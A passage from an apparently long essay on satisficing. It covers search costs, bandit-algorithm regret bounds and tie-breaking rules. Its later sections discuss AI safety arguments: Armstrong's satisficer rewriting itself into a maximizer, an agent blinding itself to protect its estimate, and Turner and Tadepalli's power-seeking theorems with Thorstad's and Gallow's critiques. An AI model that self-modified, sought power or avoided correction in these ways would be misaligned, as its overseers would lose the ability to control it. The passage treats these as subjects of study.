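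The economists' searcher is not a satisficer in this sense either. It wants the best offer it can get and accepts 0.8 only because looking further would use up more than it could expect to gain. Once we subtract the cost of looking, it has chosen the best policy available. In 1986, Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan described a related case in which a person gets the most good overall by forming a habit of aiming for what is good enough. Tucker doesn't count that as satisficing, because the habit serves the further aim of getting as much as possible.

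Few philosophers object to satisficing when information costs something. Tucker reports a consensus, shared by prominent critics of satisficing, that people who don't know all their options may take the best one they know of if it is good enough. Philosophers disagree about whether agents may satisfice when they know they could have something better without giving anything up.

Michael Byron defines satisficing as choosing means to one's end that are good enough but not the best. He argues that this is incoherent, because someone who wants as much well-being as possible frustrates their own aim by passing up a little more of it. Tucker agrees about that person. But a satisficer whose ultimate aim is at least 9 million units of well-being is not incoherent, because taking 9 million when 9 million and one are on offer still achieves that aim.

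Ben Bradley makes the simpler objection that passing up the better option is gratuitous if nothing counts against it. Tucker replies that the 9 million units are a reason to choose the option that provides them, and therefore a reason to pass over the alternatives. He compares this with a choice between giving 50 units of well-being to Joe and giving them to Jack. The 50 units would justify helping either man, and so justify passing over the other.

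The comparison is limited because Joe's 50 units and Jack's are equally good, whereas the larger amount of well-being is better than the smaller. The larger amount includes the 9 million units, so they are a reason for taking it too, and the extra unit is a further reason. Tucker's answer therefore depends on his disputed claim that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it.

Most searches have some cost, since even reading takes time, so economists could avoid this argument by saying that no information is entirely free. But if search costs fully explain why people settle for less, people's thresholds should change when those costs change, and only then.

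### Thresholds in the laboratory

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, used the experiment mentioned earlier to test whether thresholds move in this way. Students at New York University saw screens of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money, written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The students knew how the amounts were distributed. The average was about $4, large amounts were rare, and none was above $35.

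A person's final choice reveals little about how they searched. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, show that any pattern of final choices is consistent with a threshold if we don't know the order in which the person looked at the options. The experimenters therefore recorded provisional choices as well. In the main experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes per screen. Any payment for a screen was based on the option they had selected at a random moment, which they weren't told, so they had a reason to always keep their selection on the best option they had found so far.

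Another 22 students did a version with no time limit in which only the final choice counted. They missed the best option 38 percent of the time overall, and 65 percent when there were 40 options with seven operations each.

In the main experiment, 68 of the 76 students switched from lower to higher amounts more consistently than at least 95 percent of random sequences did. People would do the same if they worked through the options one at a time. The experimenters then estimated the threshold that best fitted these 68 students on each kind of screen.

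| Options on the screen | Threshold with three operations | Threshold with seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86 percent of the students' decisions to stop or go on with three operations, and about 78 percent with seven. Stopping at random would have given 50 percent. The thresholds fit a few students' decisions very poorly. Some of the misfit may come from the method, which gave everyone the same average threshold on a given kind of screen.

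Two other explanations fit the students' behavior less well. If the students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large sum straight away would have searched as long as the rest, but they stopped early. The other explanation was that the students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes. A model of such mistakes predicted that they would miss the best option 44 percent of the time on the hardest screens, but they missed it 81 percent of the time.

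The thresholds changed only partly as the economists' view implies. They were lower for the longer sums, which took more work, as the stopping rule requires when looking costs more. But they also rose with the number of options, which should have made no difference, because the rule compares the cost of the next look with the expected gain from it, and neither depends on how many other options remain. For the three-operation sums, a threshold of $9.54 would be best if each look cost about 36 cents, and a threshold of $15.54 if it cost about 8 cents, yet the sums were no easier on the larger screens.

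The students also failed to adjust to the random moment of payment. The longer they searched, the more likely it was that this moment had already passed and that anything they found would be worthless to them, so their thresholds should have fallen over time. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. Choices contradicted one another in 32 percent of the comparisons if thresholds were assumed to fall and 24 percent if they were assumed to be fixed.

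Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings, as Simon had proposed. In daily life, people often don't know what is on offer, and looking at more of a large selection helps them find out. The students may have brought this habit into the laboratory, where they didn't need it because they already knew the distribution.

The students' choice of what to look at first was closer to Weitzman's rule. In a further experiment, 21 students saw screens that mixed sums of one to nine operations, and they knew that a sum's length was unrelated to its value. Under Weitzman's rule, they would start with the shortest sums, which took the least work. Eleven tended to go from short sums to long ones, although many also worked down the screen from the top.

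Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose in a hurry from different numbers of options. People were good at picking the best of the options they had looked at. Their rule for when to stop looking had some features of both optimal search and satisficing.

The closest thing to evidence about free information is a footnote in which Caplin and colleagues explain that they wrote the sums out in words because students made hardly any mistakes with numerals. If the students had kept to a fixed threshold of around $10, they would still have missed the best option on many screens, even with numerals. Their thresholds seem to have risen or disappeared once looking became easy enough. That favours the economists' view, although the footnote gives no figures.

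## How much an agent must learn before it can be confident enough

In economists' search models, the searcher learns exactly what an offer is worth by looking at it once, but agents often have to judge an option from a few results that depend partly on luck. Whether a satisficer can then stop looking depends on how sure it must be that its option is good enough and how many results it needs to become that sure.

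### Repeated choices and regret

Researchers study this question with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round, an agent pulls one of several arms. Each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, with its row of slot machines, faces this kind of problem. The agent sees a reward only from the arm it pulls, so it can learn about an arm it is unsure about only by giving up a pull of the arm that currently looks best.

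An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm. Each round adds the best arm's average reward minus the average reward of the arm the agent pulls. If the best arm averages 0.7 and the agent pulls one that averages 0.6, its regret goes up by 0.1.

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a maximizer's regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds for any policy that does well whatever the arms' averages turn out to be. (An agent that always pulls the first arm has no regret if that arm is the best, but it does badly otherwise.) Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, work out the bound for normally distributed rewards. If the rewards have standard deviation σ and an arm's average is Δ below the best, then over T rounds the agent must pull that arm at least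 about

(2σ²/Δ²) log T

times, where log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 691 pulls in a million rounds and 1,036 in a billion.

A maximizer can never drop an arm for good, because a run of bad luck may have made the best arm look poor, and without that arm it would expect to earn less in every later round. The more rounds remain, the smaller the chance of this mistake has to be, and the more pulls the agent would need before dropping an arm. It therefore never stops exploring, although it explores less and less often.

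### Tolerating some error

Reverdy and colleagues give their satisficer two thresholds, one for an arm's average reward and one for the agent's confidence. The agent must believe, with probability greater than 1 − δ, that its arm's average reward reaches the first threshold. Here δ is the probability of error that the agent tolerates.

This is a chance constraint, which is stricter than an expected-utility satisficer's criterion. Suppose an arm's average is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected reward is 0.6, so an expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 accepts it straight away. With δ = 0.05, the agent in Reverdy and colleagues' paper doesn't, because the arm has only an even chance of being good enough.

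They also redefine regret, so that the agent has it only when its arm falls short of the threshold and it isn't yet confident enough about that arm. If δ is above 0, they conclude, total regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the agent runs, and the agent settles on a set of acceptable arms after a finite time. If δ is 0, the agent wants certainty, which it can't get in finite time, so it "will never stop exploring". They claim its regret must then grow with the logarithm of time, as a maximizer's does.

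This seems to settle the dispute over whether a satisficer stops looking or keeps checking out of doubt. It would stop if it tolerates some error and keep checking if it tolerates none. But the result follows partly from how regret is defined. Once the agent is confident enough, it counts as having no further regret, even if its arm is really below the threshold and it goes on pulling that arm forever.

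### The price of confidence

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many pulls the agent needs. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the pulls are independent. After n pulls, the chance that the observed average is too high by at least ε is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by at least ε.

Now suppose the agent accepts an arm if its average over n pulls reaches the threshold. If the arm's true average is 0.1 above the threshold, the agent wrongly rejects it with probability at most e^(−0.02n). If the true average is 0.1 below, the agent wrongly accepts it with at most the same probability. To bring this down to δ, the agent needs

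n = log(1/δ) / 0.02 = 50 log(1/δ)

pulls. The table gives the number for this margin and two others.

| Distance from the threshold | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | One chance in a million of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 | 58 | 173 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 231 | 691 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 69,078 |

No number of pulls brings the chance of error to zero, but with a margin of 0.1, the agent can divide that chance by ten with only about 115 more pulls, however small it already is. An arm ten times closer to the threshold takes a hundred times as many pulls to judge with the same confidence, though a mistake about it also matters less.

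A better test would not change this pattern much. Reverdy and colleagues report a lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis for arms with rewards of either 0 or 1. An agent needs at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pulls to find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ.

These figures are limits on how often the test misleads the agent. How sure the agent should be about a particular arm also depends on what it believed before the test. The limits apply only if the agent fixes the number of pulls in advance. If it checks the average after every pull and accepts the arm the first time the average is good enough, it has many more chances to be misled.

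### Bounded regret without settling

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, show that a satisficer can keep its expected regret within a fixed limit without tolerating error, provided at least one arm's average is above the threshold. In their measure, whenever the agent pulls an arm whose average is below the threshold, its regret rises by the difference, however confident it was.

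In their simplest method, the agent pulls each arm once. After that, if any arm's observed average reaches the threshold, the agent pulls the arm with the highest observed average. If none does, it pulls one at random.

To see why this works, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one arm's mean reward is 0.1 above the threshold while the other's is 0.1 below. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the bad arm still looks good after n pulls is at most e^(−0.02n). These probabilities sum to about 50 over all n, so the agent can expect to pull the bad arm because it looks good at most about 50 times, however long it runs. By the same reasoning, it can expect to pull the good arm at random, while that arm looks bad, at most about 50 times. Random pulls choose each arm equally often on average, so the same bound applies to random pulls of the bad arm. The agent can therefore expect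 to pull the bad arm at most about 100 times in total, and each pull falls 0.1 short of the threshold on average, so its total expected regret is at most about 10.

An agent that tests an arm and then commits to it can do far worse. If it has a 5 percent chance of committing to the bad arm, its expected loss over a million rounds is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 5,000. Michel and colleagues point out that any fixed chance of error makes the expected loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

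They also explain why the logarithmic bound for δ = 0 doesn't apply to a satisficer. Reverdy and colleagues took the bound from a problem in which the agent pulls several arms in each round and has to find all of the best ones, but a satisficer needs only one arm that is good enough.

Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. A satisficer can stop exploring other arms while the one it is using looks good enough, but it should keep observing that arm's rewards. Observing them takes no extra pulls here, because each pull produces both a reward and an observation. This is free information in the sense of Good's theorem, and the agent can act on it by switching arms.

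A maximizer can't do the same because an arm's own rewards don't show whether another arm is better, whereas a satisficer can compare those rewards with a fixed number. Michel and colleagues built on work by Bubeck and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that a maximizer's regret can also stay bounded if the maximizer knows a number between the best arm's average reward and the second-best arm's.

The agent in Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) has a threshold for what counts as a good enough average reward. To score an arm, it subtracts the threshold from the arm's observed average and multiplies the difference by the number of times it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has pulled one arm seven times, averaging 0.4, and another twice, averaging 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7, the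 scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so it pulls the second arm, which it has tried less often and which might still prove good enough. At a threshold of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it pulls the first arm despite its lower average, because it has more evidence that this arm is good enough.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some arm is above the threshold, the agent will eventually pull only such arms. They also argue that if the threshold is midway between the best and second-best averages, the agent's ordinary regret is finite. They say in a footnote that the second proof relies on approximations, but their simulations agree with it.

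With that threshold, only the best arm is good enough, so satisficing and maximizing are the same. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) also uses a threshold that only the best arm meets, and measures ordinary regret to compare satisficing methods with maximizing ones. With a lower threshold, ordinary regret can keep growing after the satisficer's regret has stopped. If the threshold is 0.5 and the agent settles on an arm averaging 0.6 when the best averages 0.8, its satisficing regret stops growing, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 per round.

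### Many arms, or none that is good enough

With enough arms, a maximizer may spend all its time searching for the best one. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider K arms that resemble the economists' offers, since each always gives the same reward and the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t pulls, no method has more than a t/K chance of having found the best arm. But an agent that accepts any reward of at least 1 − ε needs only about 1/ε pulls, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion.

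Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, does badly when the number of arms is unlimited. It never pulls the same arm twice, because there is always a better one it hasn't tried. Russo and Van Roy discount rewards by a factor α for each round of delay. With α = 0.99, Thompson sampling has a total discounted regret of 50, while an agent that keeps pulling the first arm it finds whose reward is at least 0.9 has a regret of at most 10.

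The two agents also need different amounts of information. Identifying the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits, and the number grows without limit as arms are added, whereas finding the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits, however many arms there are. But Russo and Van Roy measure both agents against the best arm, so their agent, like the economists' searcher, settles for less because time is valuable.

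Noisy rewards make a large number of arms harder to handle. An agent using Michel and colleagues' method may have to try a great many bad arms, and some may be so close to the threshold that it takes a very long time to rule them out. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this with a method that works in rounds, each lasting many pulls:

- The agent runs an ordinary maximizing method for a while, then picks one of the pulls at random and takes that arm as its candidate.
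- It pulls the candidate a set number of times to gather evidence.
- It goes on pulling the candidate for as long as a cautious estimate of its average, which allows for bad luck, stays at or above the threshold. If the estimate falls below, the agent starts a new and longer round.

The agent drops any candidate that it can't show to be good enough, even if it hasn't shown that the candidate is bad. As the rounds get longer, the candidates get better and the estimates more precise, so the agent becomes less likely to need another round.

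If the best arm is Δ above the threshold, the expected regret with K arms is at most about K/Δ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and Feng and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on every problem. This limit is constant but can still be large, since setting the threshold ten times closer to the best arm makes it about ten times higher. Their method also works for some problems with infinitely many arms, such as choosing a price, if similar arms have similar averages.

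If no arm reaches the threshold, any agent's regret against the threshold grows in proportion to time. In that case, Feng and colleagues' agent does about as well against the best arm as the maximizing method it uses to search. Michel and colleagues' method has a similar fallback, with ordinary regret that grows only logarithmically with time. Neither agent needs to find out beforehand whether its threshold is achievable.

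All these limits apply to averages over many possible runs, and an average can be low even if a few runs go very badly. Feng and colleagues show that their agent has a small chance of losing an amount proportional to the total number of rounds. They therefore give a second version that makes large losses much rarer and raises the expected regret by no more than a constant. The increase is far larger for ordinary regret, because any method that makes large losses this rare must let its expected regret grow as a power of time instead of a logarithm.

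*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) uses the same three steps for choices that consume limited resources. Its limit on the loss from each use of a candidate is higher when the scarcest resource is smaller relative to the number of rounds.

### When the arms change

Most of these results assume that each arm's average stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, let the averages change at times the agent doesn't know. Some arm is always above the threshold, but which one can change. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a single change makes the satisficer's worst-case regret grow with the logarithm of time again. With several changes, it grows in proportion to the number of stable periods multiplied by that logarithm.

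Suppose one arm is 0.1 above the threshold and another is 0.1 below, and they later swap. To notice quickly, the agent must be ready to leave its arm after a short run of poor rewards. But good arms also have such runs by chance, and the agent will see more of them the longer it continues. To keep the chance of a false alarm from any one run to at most 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, it needs about 50 log T rewards, by the same formula as before. That is about 345 rewards over a thousand rounds and 691 over a million, and after a real swap these rewards average 0.1 below the threshold.

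In a world that may change, the agent can therefore never be fully certain, but the regret this causes grows very slowly. If the agent knew when the changes would happen, it could start again after each one, and its regret would not depend on the length of time. Zhang and colleagues also find that regret can stay constant if one arm is always above the threshold and no arm ever falls below it after being above it. Arms can then improve any number of times, so the danger is that an acceptable arm will become unacceptable without warning.

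### A plan with no second chance

A bandit agent that chooses a bad arm loses a little, sees the poor rewards and switches. An agent that launches an irreversible plan can't switch, so anything it learns after the launch comes too late to use. Michel and colleagues' method doesn't help here, because it finds bad arms by using them. The agent has to test before it commits, so it must tolerate some chance of error if it is ever to act.

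How much risk of error the agent should tolerate depends on the stakes. Suppose a plan is either 0.1 above the threshold or 0.1 below, the agent can test it in simulation, and launching a bad plan is as bad as running a million tests. If we treat Hoeffding's bound as the chance of a mistaken launch, the expected total loss from tests and mistakes is lowest at about 495 tests, which leave a 1 in 20,000 chance of error. If launching a bad plan is as bad as running a billion tests, the best number is about 841. An agent that always stops at 95 percent confidence would run 150 tests in both cases. Raising the stakes a thousandfold less than doubles the best number of tests, but whoever sets δ still has to take the stakes into account.

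A satisficer that tests plans one after another and takes the first to pass also needs a stricter test. If 20 bad plans each have a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To keep the overall chance of error below 5 percent, the agent must reduce each bad plan's chance of passing to 0.25 percent, which takes 300 tests per plan instead of 150. With a million bad plans, it would take 841 tests per plan.

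A good average may also be the wrong requirement for a single plan. Reverdy and colleagues give the example of an animal that needs a certain amount of food each day. A good average is enough if the animal makes many small choices a day, because the good and bad results even out, but if it makes only one, that result has to be good enough by itself. For such cases, they call a reward a success if it reaches some level, and require an arm's probability of success to reach a threshold.

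Confirming that a plan has a high probability of success takes many more tests than the earlier table suggests. Even if the plan never fails a test, the agent needs 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that it works at least 95 percent of the time, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it works at least 99.9 percent of the time. Cutting the chance of error from 5 percent to one in a million takes fewer than five times as many tests, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate the agent will accept takes about ten times as many. This matters for Bostrom's paperclip agent and Yudkowsky's broom, but a satisficer that requires only a 95 percent success rate avoids most of this testing.

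Simulated tests also show only how the plan performs in the simulator, so running more of them can't reveal a flaw in the simulator itself, just as recounting paperclips can't reveal a faulty memory. The agent may do better to try the plan on a small scale or carry it out in stages. If the first stage goes badly and the agent can still turn back, it has some of the bandit agent's ability to learn from a mistake before being committed to it.

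## Which of the good-enough plans a satisficer picks

Several plans may give a satisficer the confidence it requires, and some involve more looking than others. When its best plan without looking already meets the threshold, its tie-breaking rule determines whether it looks.

### Least effort, the best plan, or a random pick

Suppose an agent chooses the acceptable plan that takes the least effort. If looking takes any effort and can't save effort later, this agent looks only if it has to. If looking takes no effort, the rule leaves a tie, and the agent needs another rule to break it.

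Gathering information sometimes saves effort. Suppose an agent needs a loaf of bread, and any loaf will do. One shop is 10 minutes away but is open only half the time. Another is always open and is 15 minutes from both home and the first shop. Going straight to the second shop takes 15 minutes, and trying the nearer one first takes 17.5 on average. If the agent first makes a one-minute call to check whether the nearer shop is open, the errand takes 13.5 minutes on average, including the call. The laziest agent therefore makes the call, because it is a maximizer about effort and values information that saves it.

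An agent that picks the best acceptable plan gathers information whenever doing so has positive value. The best acceptable plan is also the best plan overall, so the threshold matters only if no plan meets it.

If a satisficer picks among its acceptable plans at random, with equal probability, its chance of gathering information is the share of those plans that include doing so. If seven of its ten acceptable plans begin with an inquiry, it inquires 70 percent of the time. It does this without wanting the information, and the answers might not affect anything it does next.

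The 70 percent also depends on how the agent counts its plans. If it could make each of the seven inquiries by letter or by telephone, and it counts these as different plans, then 14 of its 17 acceptable plans begin with an inquiry. It would then inquire 82 percent of the time, even though the answers are no more useful than before.

In the earlier example with plans A and B, an agent with a threshold of 5.5 had three acceptable policies, two of which included the free test. The least-effort agent skips the test if running it takes any effort, the agent that wants the best plan always runs it, and the random chooser runs it two times in three. At a threshold of 5, taking B with or without the test also becomes acceptable, so the random chooser runs the test three times in five.

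A satisficer that picks at random can be very likely to make an observation with many possible results, because each result can lead to a different act, which multiplies the number of policies that include the observation. Savage's grape buyer had 4 policies without an observation and 1,024 with one. If the buyer's threshold were so low that every policy passed, a random pick would include the observation 99.6 percent of the time.

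The 95 percent rule for Yudkowsky's broom allows a flood because, as Arbital acknowledges, "we haven't yet forbidden excess efforts". For the same reason, it allows the broom to inspect the cauldron a thousand times. The least-effort rule would probably prevent both, but it would also make the broom skip a quick second look that its owner might have liked. A designer who wanted the second look without the flood would have to specify both requirements.

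### A satisficer that becomes a maximizer

The least-effort rule has its own danger if the agent can rewrite itself. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9, so it is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. If it turned itself into a maximizer with the same utility function, it could expect at least as many paperclips, because a maximizer always picks the plan with the highest expected utility. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others would punish it for being a maximizer.) If the agent's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the threshold.

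This argument is about effort, so it applies most directly to the agent least inclined to gather information. To save itself work, that agent might create a successor that gathers information whenever doing so has any value. An agent that always takes the best acceptable plan has no need to change, since it already behaves like a maximizer. An agent that chooses at random among acceptable plans becomes a maximizer in proportion to how many of those plans involve becoming one.

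Armstrong's readers objected that an agent already at its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. One reply was that an agent content to remain a satisficer forever would never get anything done. But an agent can reach its threshold by simply making ten paperclips and then stopping. For such an agent, becoming a maximiser is permitted but unnecessary, as is running a free test.

Another reader thought that a satisficer had a reason to avoid the change, because a maximizer would give up a guaranteed 20 paperclips for a 90 percent chance of an astronomically large number and a 10 percent chance of none. But Armstrong's satisficer accepts either option, since both have an expected utility above 9. It would refuse the gamble if paperclips beyond the ninth added nothing to its utility, because the gamble would then have an expected utility of 8.1 and only the guaranteed 20 would reach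 9.

A commenter, BruceyB, offered a case in which the agent does have to change. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she may take 9 paperclips, or decline them and get 10. BruceyB assumes that she would take the 9, because 9 is good enough. Her expected utility is then 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would choose the 10, raising the expected utility to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

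Sally's problem comes from her tie-breaking rule. After she wins, holding out for 10 is as acceptable as taking 9. If she chose between them at random, she would expect 8.75 at the start and would still need to change. If she took the best acceptable option, she would expect 9 and could stay as she is. She could also choose a whole policy before the toss and keep to it. Armstrong added to his post that satisficers who commit to a policy this way would already behave as maximizers in many situations. One commenter replied that they remain closer to the original satisficer, because the old tie-breaking rule still applies whenever several policies are good enough.

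If an agent would lose by looking at information and then choosing at random, it can also avoid that loss by becoming a maximizer, as in the example with plans D and E. But if it already has a good-enough plan, it can just choose not to look.

The discussion under Armstrong's post also covered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. According to one participant, this agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, to avoid receiving more information. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that it has ten paperclips, otherwise has none, and can't make any more. Its expected utility is 9. Counting the paperclips would have a 90 percent chance of raising this to 10 and a 10 percent chance of lowering it to 0. The agent therefore refuses to count, because the rule protects its estimate rather than the actual number of paperclips.

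### Counting the goals that favour survival

Armstrong's argument requires an agent that can rewrite itself. In 2021, Alexander Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that satisficers resemble maximizers even without this ability, because they too tend to choose options that keep more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of this claim in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A retargetable decision-maker is one whose choice we can redirect by changing a setting, such as its utility function.

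Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Their satisficer has a threshold of 3 and picks at random among the outcomes that reach it. When death is worth 0, only the two fruits reach the threshold, so Pac-Man survives. In the other four cases, death and one fruit reach it, so he has an even chance of surviving.

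A maximizer chooses survival in four cases and death in two. A different tie-breaking rule can reverse the satisficer's tendency. If the satisficer takes the easiest acceptable outcome, and dying is easier than reaching either fruit, it chooses death whenever death is worth at least 3.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 cases | 0 | 2 |
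| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The easiest outcome worth at least 3, if dying is easiest | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the six assignments favour survival under every rule they tabulate, but by their own figures only a third do for the satisficer. Their theorem is only that at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death, which still holds for the satisficer because none of its assignments favours death.

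The proof works by swapping utilities. If an assignment makes the agent more likely to die than to get a fruit, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes survival more likely, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. Each assignment that favours death therefore leads to two that favour survival, and no two swaps lead to the same assignment. More generally, if one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A copy is a set of options we can get from the smaller set by swapping outcome labels.

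The argument requires the agent's choice to depend only on the expected utilities of its options. The satisficer that takes the easiest acceptable outcome does not meet this condition, because its choice also depends on effort. The argument also counts every rearrangement of the utilities equally, however strange the resulting goal.

The larger set must also include real copies of the smaller set, not just more options. Suppose that going right offers only two gambles, one with a 70 percent chance of the cherry and a 30 percent chance of the apple, and the other with these chances reversed. The right still has two options and the left has one, but no swap of labels turns certain death into a gamble. If the utilities are 10, 8 and 0, a maximizer now chooses death in four of the six cases, because death is worth 8 or 10 in those cases and neither gamble can be worth more than 7.

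### Keeping options open and finding things out

Looking usually changes what an agent can reliably bring about, not which outcomes it can reach. Suppose an apple is in one of two closed boxes and a cherry is in the other, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It could end up with either fruit whether or not it looks inside, but looking lets it choose which one it gets.

A maximizer that prefers one of the fruits will look, but this already follows from Good's theorem, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives no further reason to expect it. Without looking, the agent can get only an even gamble between the fruits, and no swap of labels turns that gamble into a guaranteed apple. The agent can get the same gamble after looking, by ignoring what it sees, but that gives it no reason to look.

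Counting policies gives a different answer. The agent has two policies without looking, one for each box, and four with looking, because it can take either box in response to each of the two things it might see. An agent that accepts all six and picks one at random looks with probability 2/3. Turner and Tadepalli instead count distributions over outcomes, so policies that lead to the same distribution count only once.

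Looking adds possible outcomes if the agent's utility depends on what it sees. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, an agent plays *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, and its reward depends on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions lead a maximizing agent to leave. The agent leaves to see a particular screen, not to learn something that would help it choose, though its behavior looks like curiosity.

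A learning program must also explore well before anyone can retarget it in this way. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward would send it elsewhere. In this example the ability to explore comes before the tendency to keep options open rather than resulting from it. Turner and Tadepalli also admit that they don't see how to apply their theorem to problems with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, where it would often have a great deal to learn by looking.

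Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* comes closer to a result about information. He imagines a superintelligent maximizer with desires drawn at random, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to please it. Given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. When it has more than two plans to choose from, though, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance.

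A plan whose result is certain is worth however much the agent happens to desire that result. A plan with many possible results is worth an average of what those results are worth, and averages are less often extreme. The certain plan is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three plans that leave different amounts to chance have a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being the best.

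In the box example, this suggests that random desires would favour looking, because looking can make the apple certain. But if the agent also cares which box the apple came from, looking and then taking the apple still leaves that to chance. Gallow also allows for desires about the act itself, so the agent might dislike opening boxes, in which case looking would not be free in Good's sense.

Gallow finds a separate bias towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Nine of its ten plans begin with waiting. If its desires are random, each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits on the first day 90 percent of the time. A satisficer that picks at random among the prizes it finds acceptable also waits 90 percent of the time on average, provided at least one is acceptable. The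 agent knows all the prizes from the start, so waiting keeps its options open but gives it no new information.

This isn't a bias towards staying alive either. Gallow offers his agent a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one of its plans takes the safe option immediately. Most plans therefore begin with roulette, and an agent that commits to a whole plan will probably play.

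### What a count of goals can predict

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes a theorem about maximizers that Turner and four colleagues proved and that Turner and Tadepalli later generalized. He argues that the theorem supports claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about taking power over people. He also thinks that counting possible goals is little help in predicting what agents will do when their designers choose their goals with care. For example, someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values of these acts among them would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her.

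Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. In the theorem, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few goals favour it. Thorstad replaces it with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states isn't what matters. If the agent would go to Dreamland, its designers could easily keep it harmless. The random chooser's 70 percent rate of inquiry has a similar weakness, since splitting each inquiry into two raised it to 82 percent.

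Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. They exclude agents that share human interests and agents whose decisions nobody can retarget. They worry that a useful general-purpose agent must be easy to direct towards many different goals, and they speculate that advanced training would therefore produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward. Thorstad answers that this claim goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument. He seems right, since being able to give an agent many goals is different from choosing one at random.

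Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach many different goals from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. A satisficer that turns down free information also passes up something that would help it, even when it has no reason not to look. An argument that agents will cause a catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that they will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

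Thorstad also doubts that designers would have to rely on giving a superintelligent agent a crude goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was no longer among the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its refusal shows that it could recognize the problem with the plan, but is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would act.

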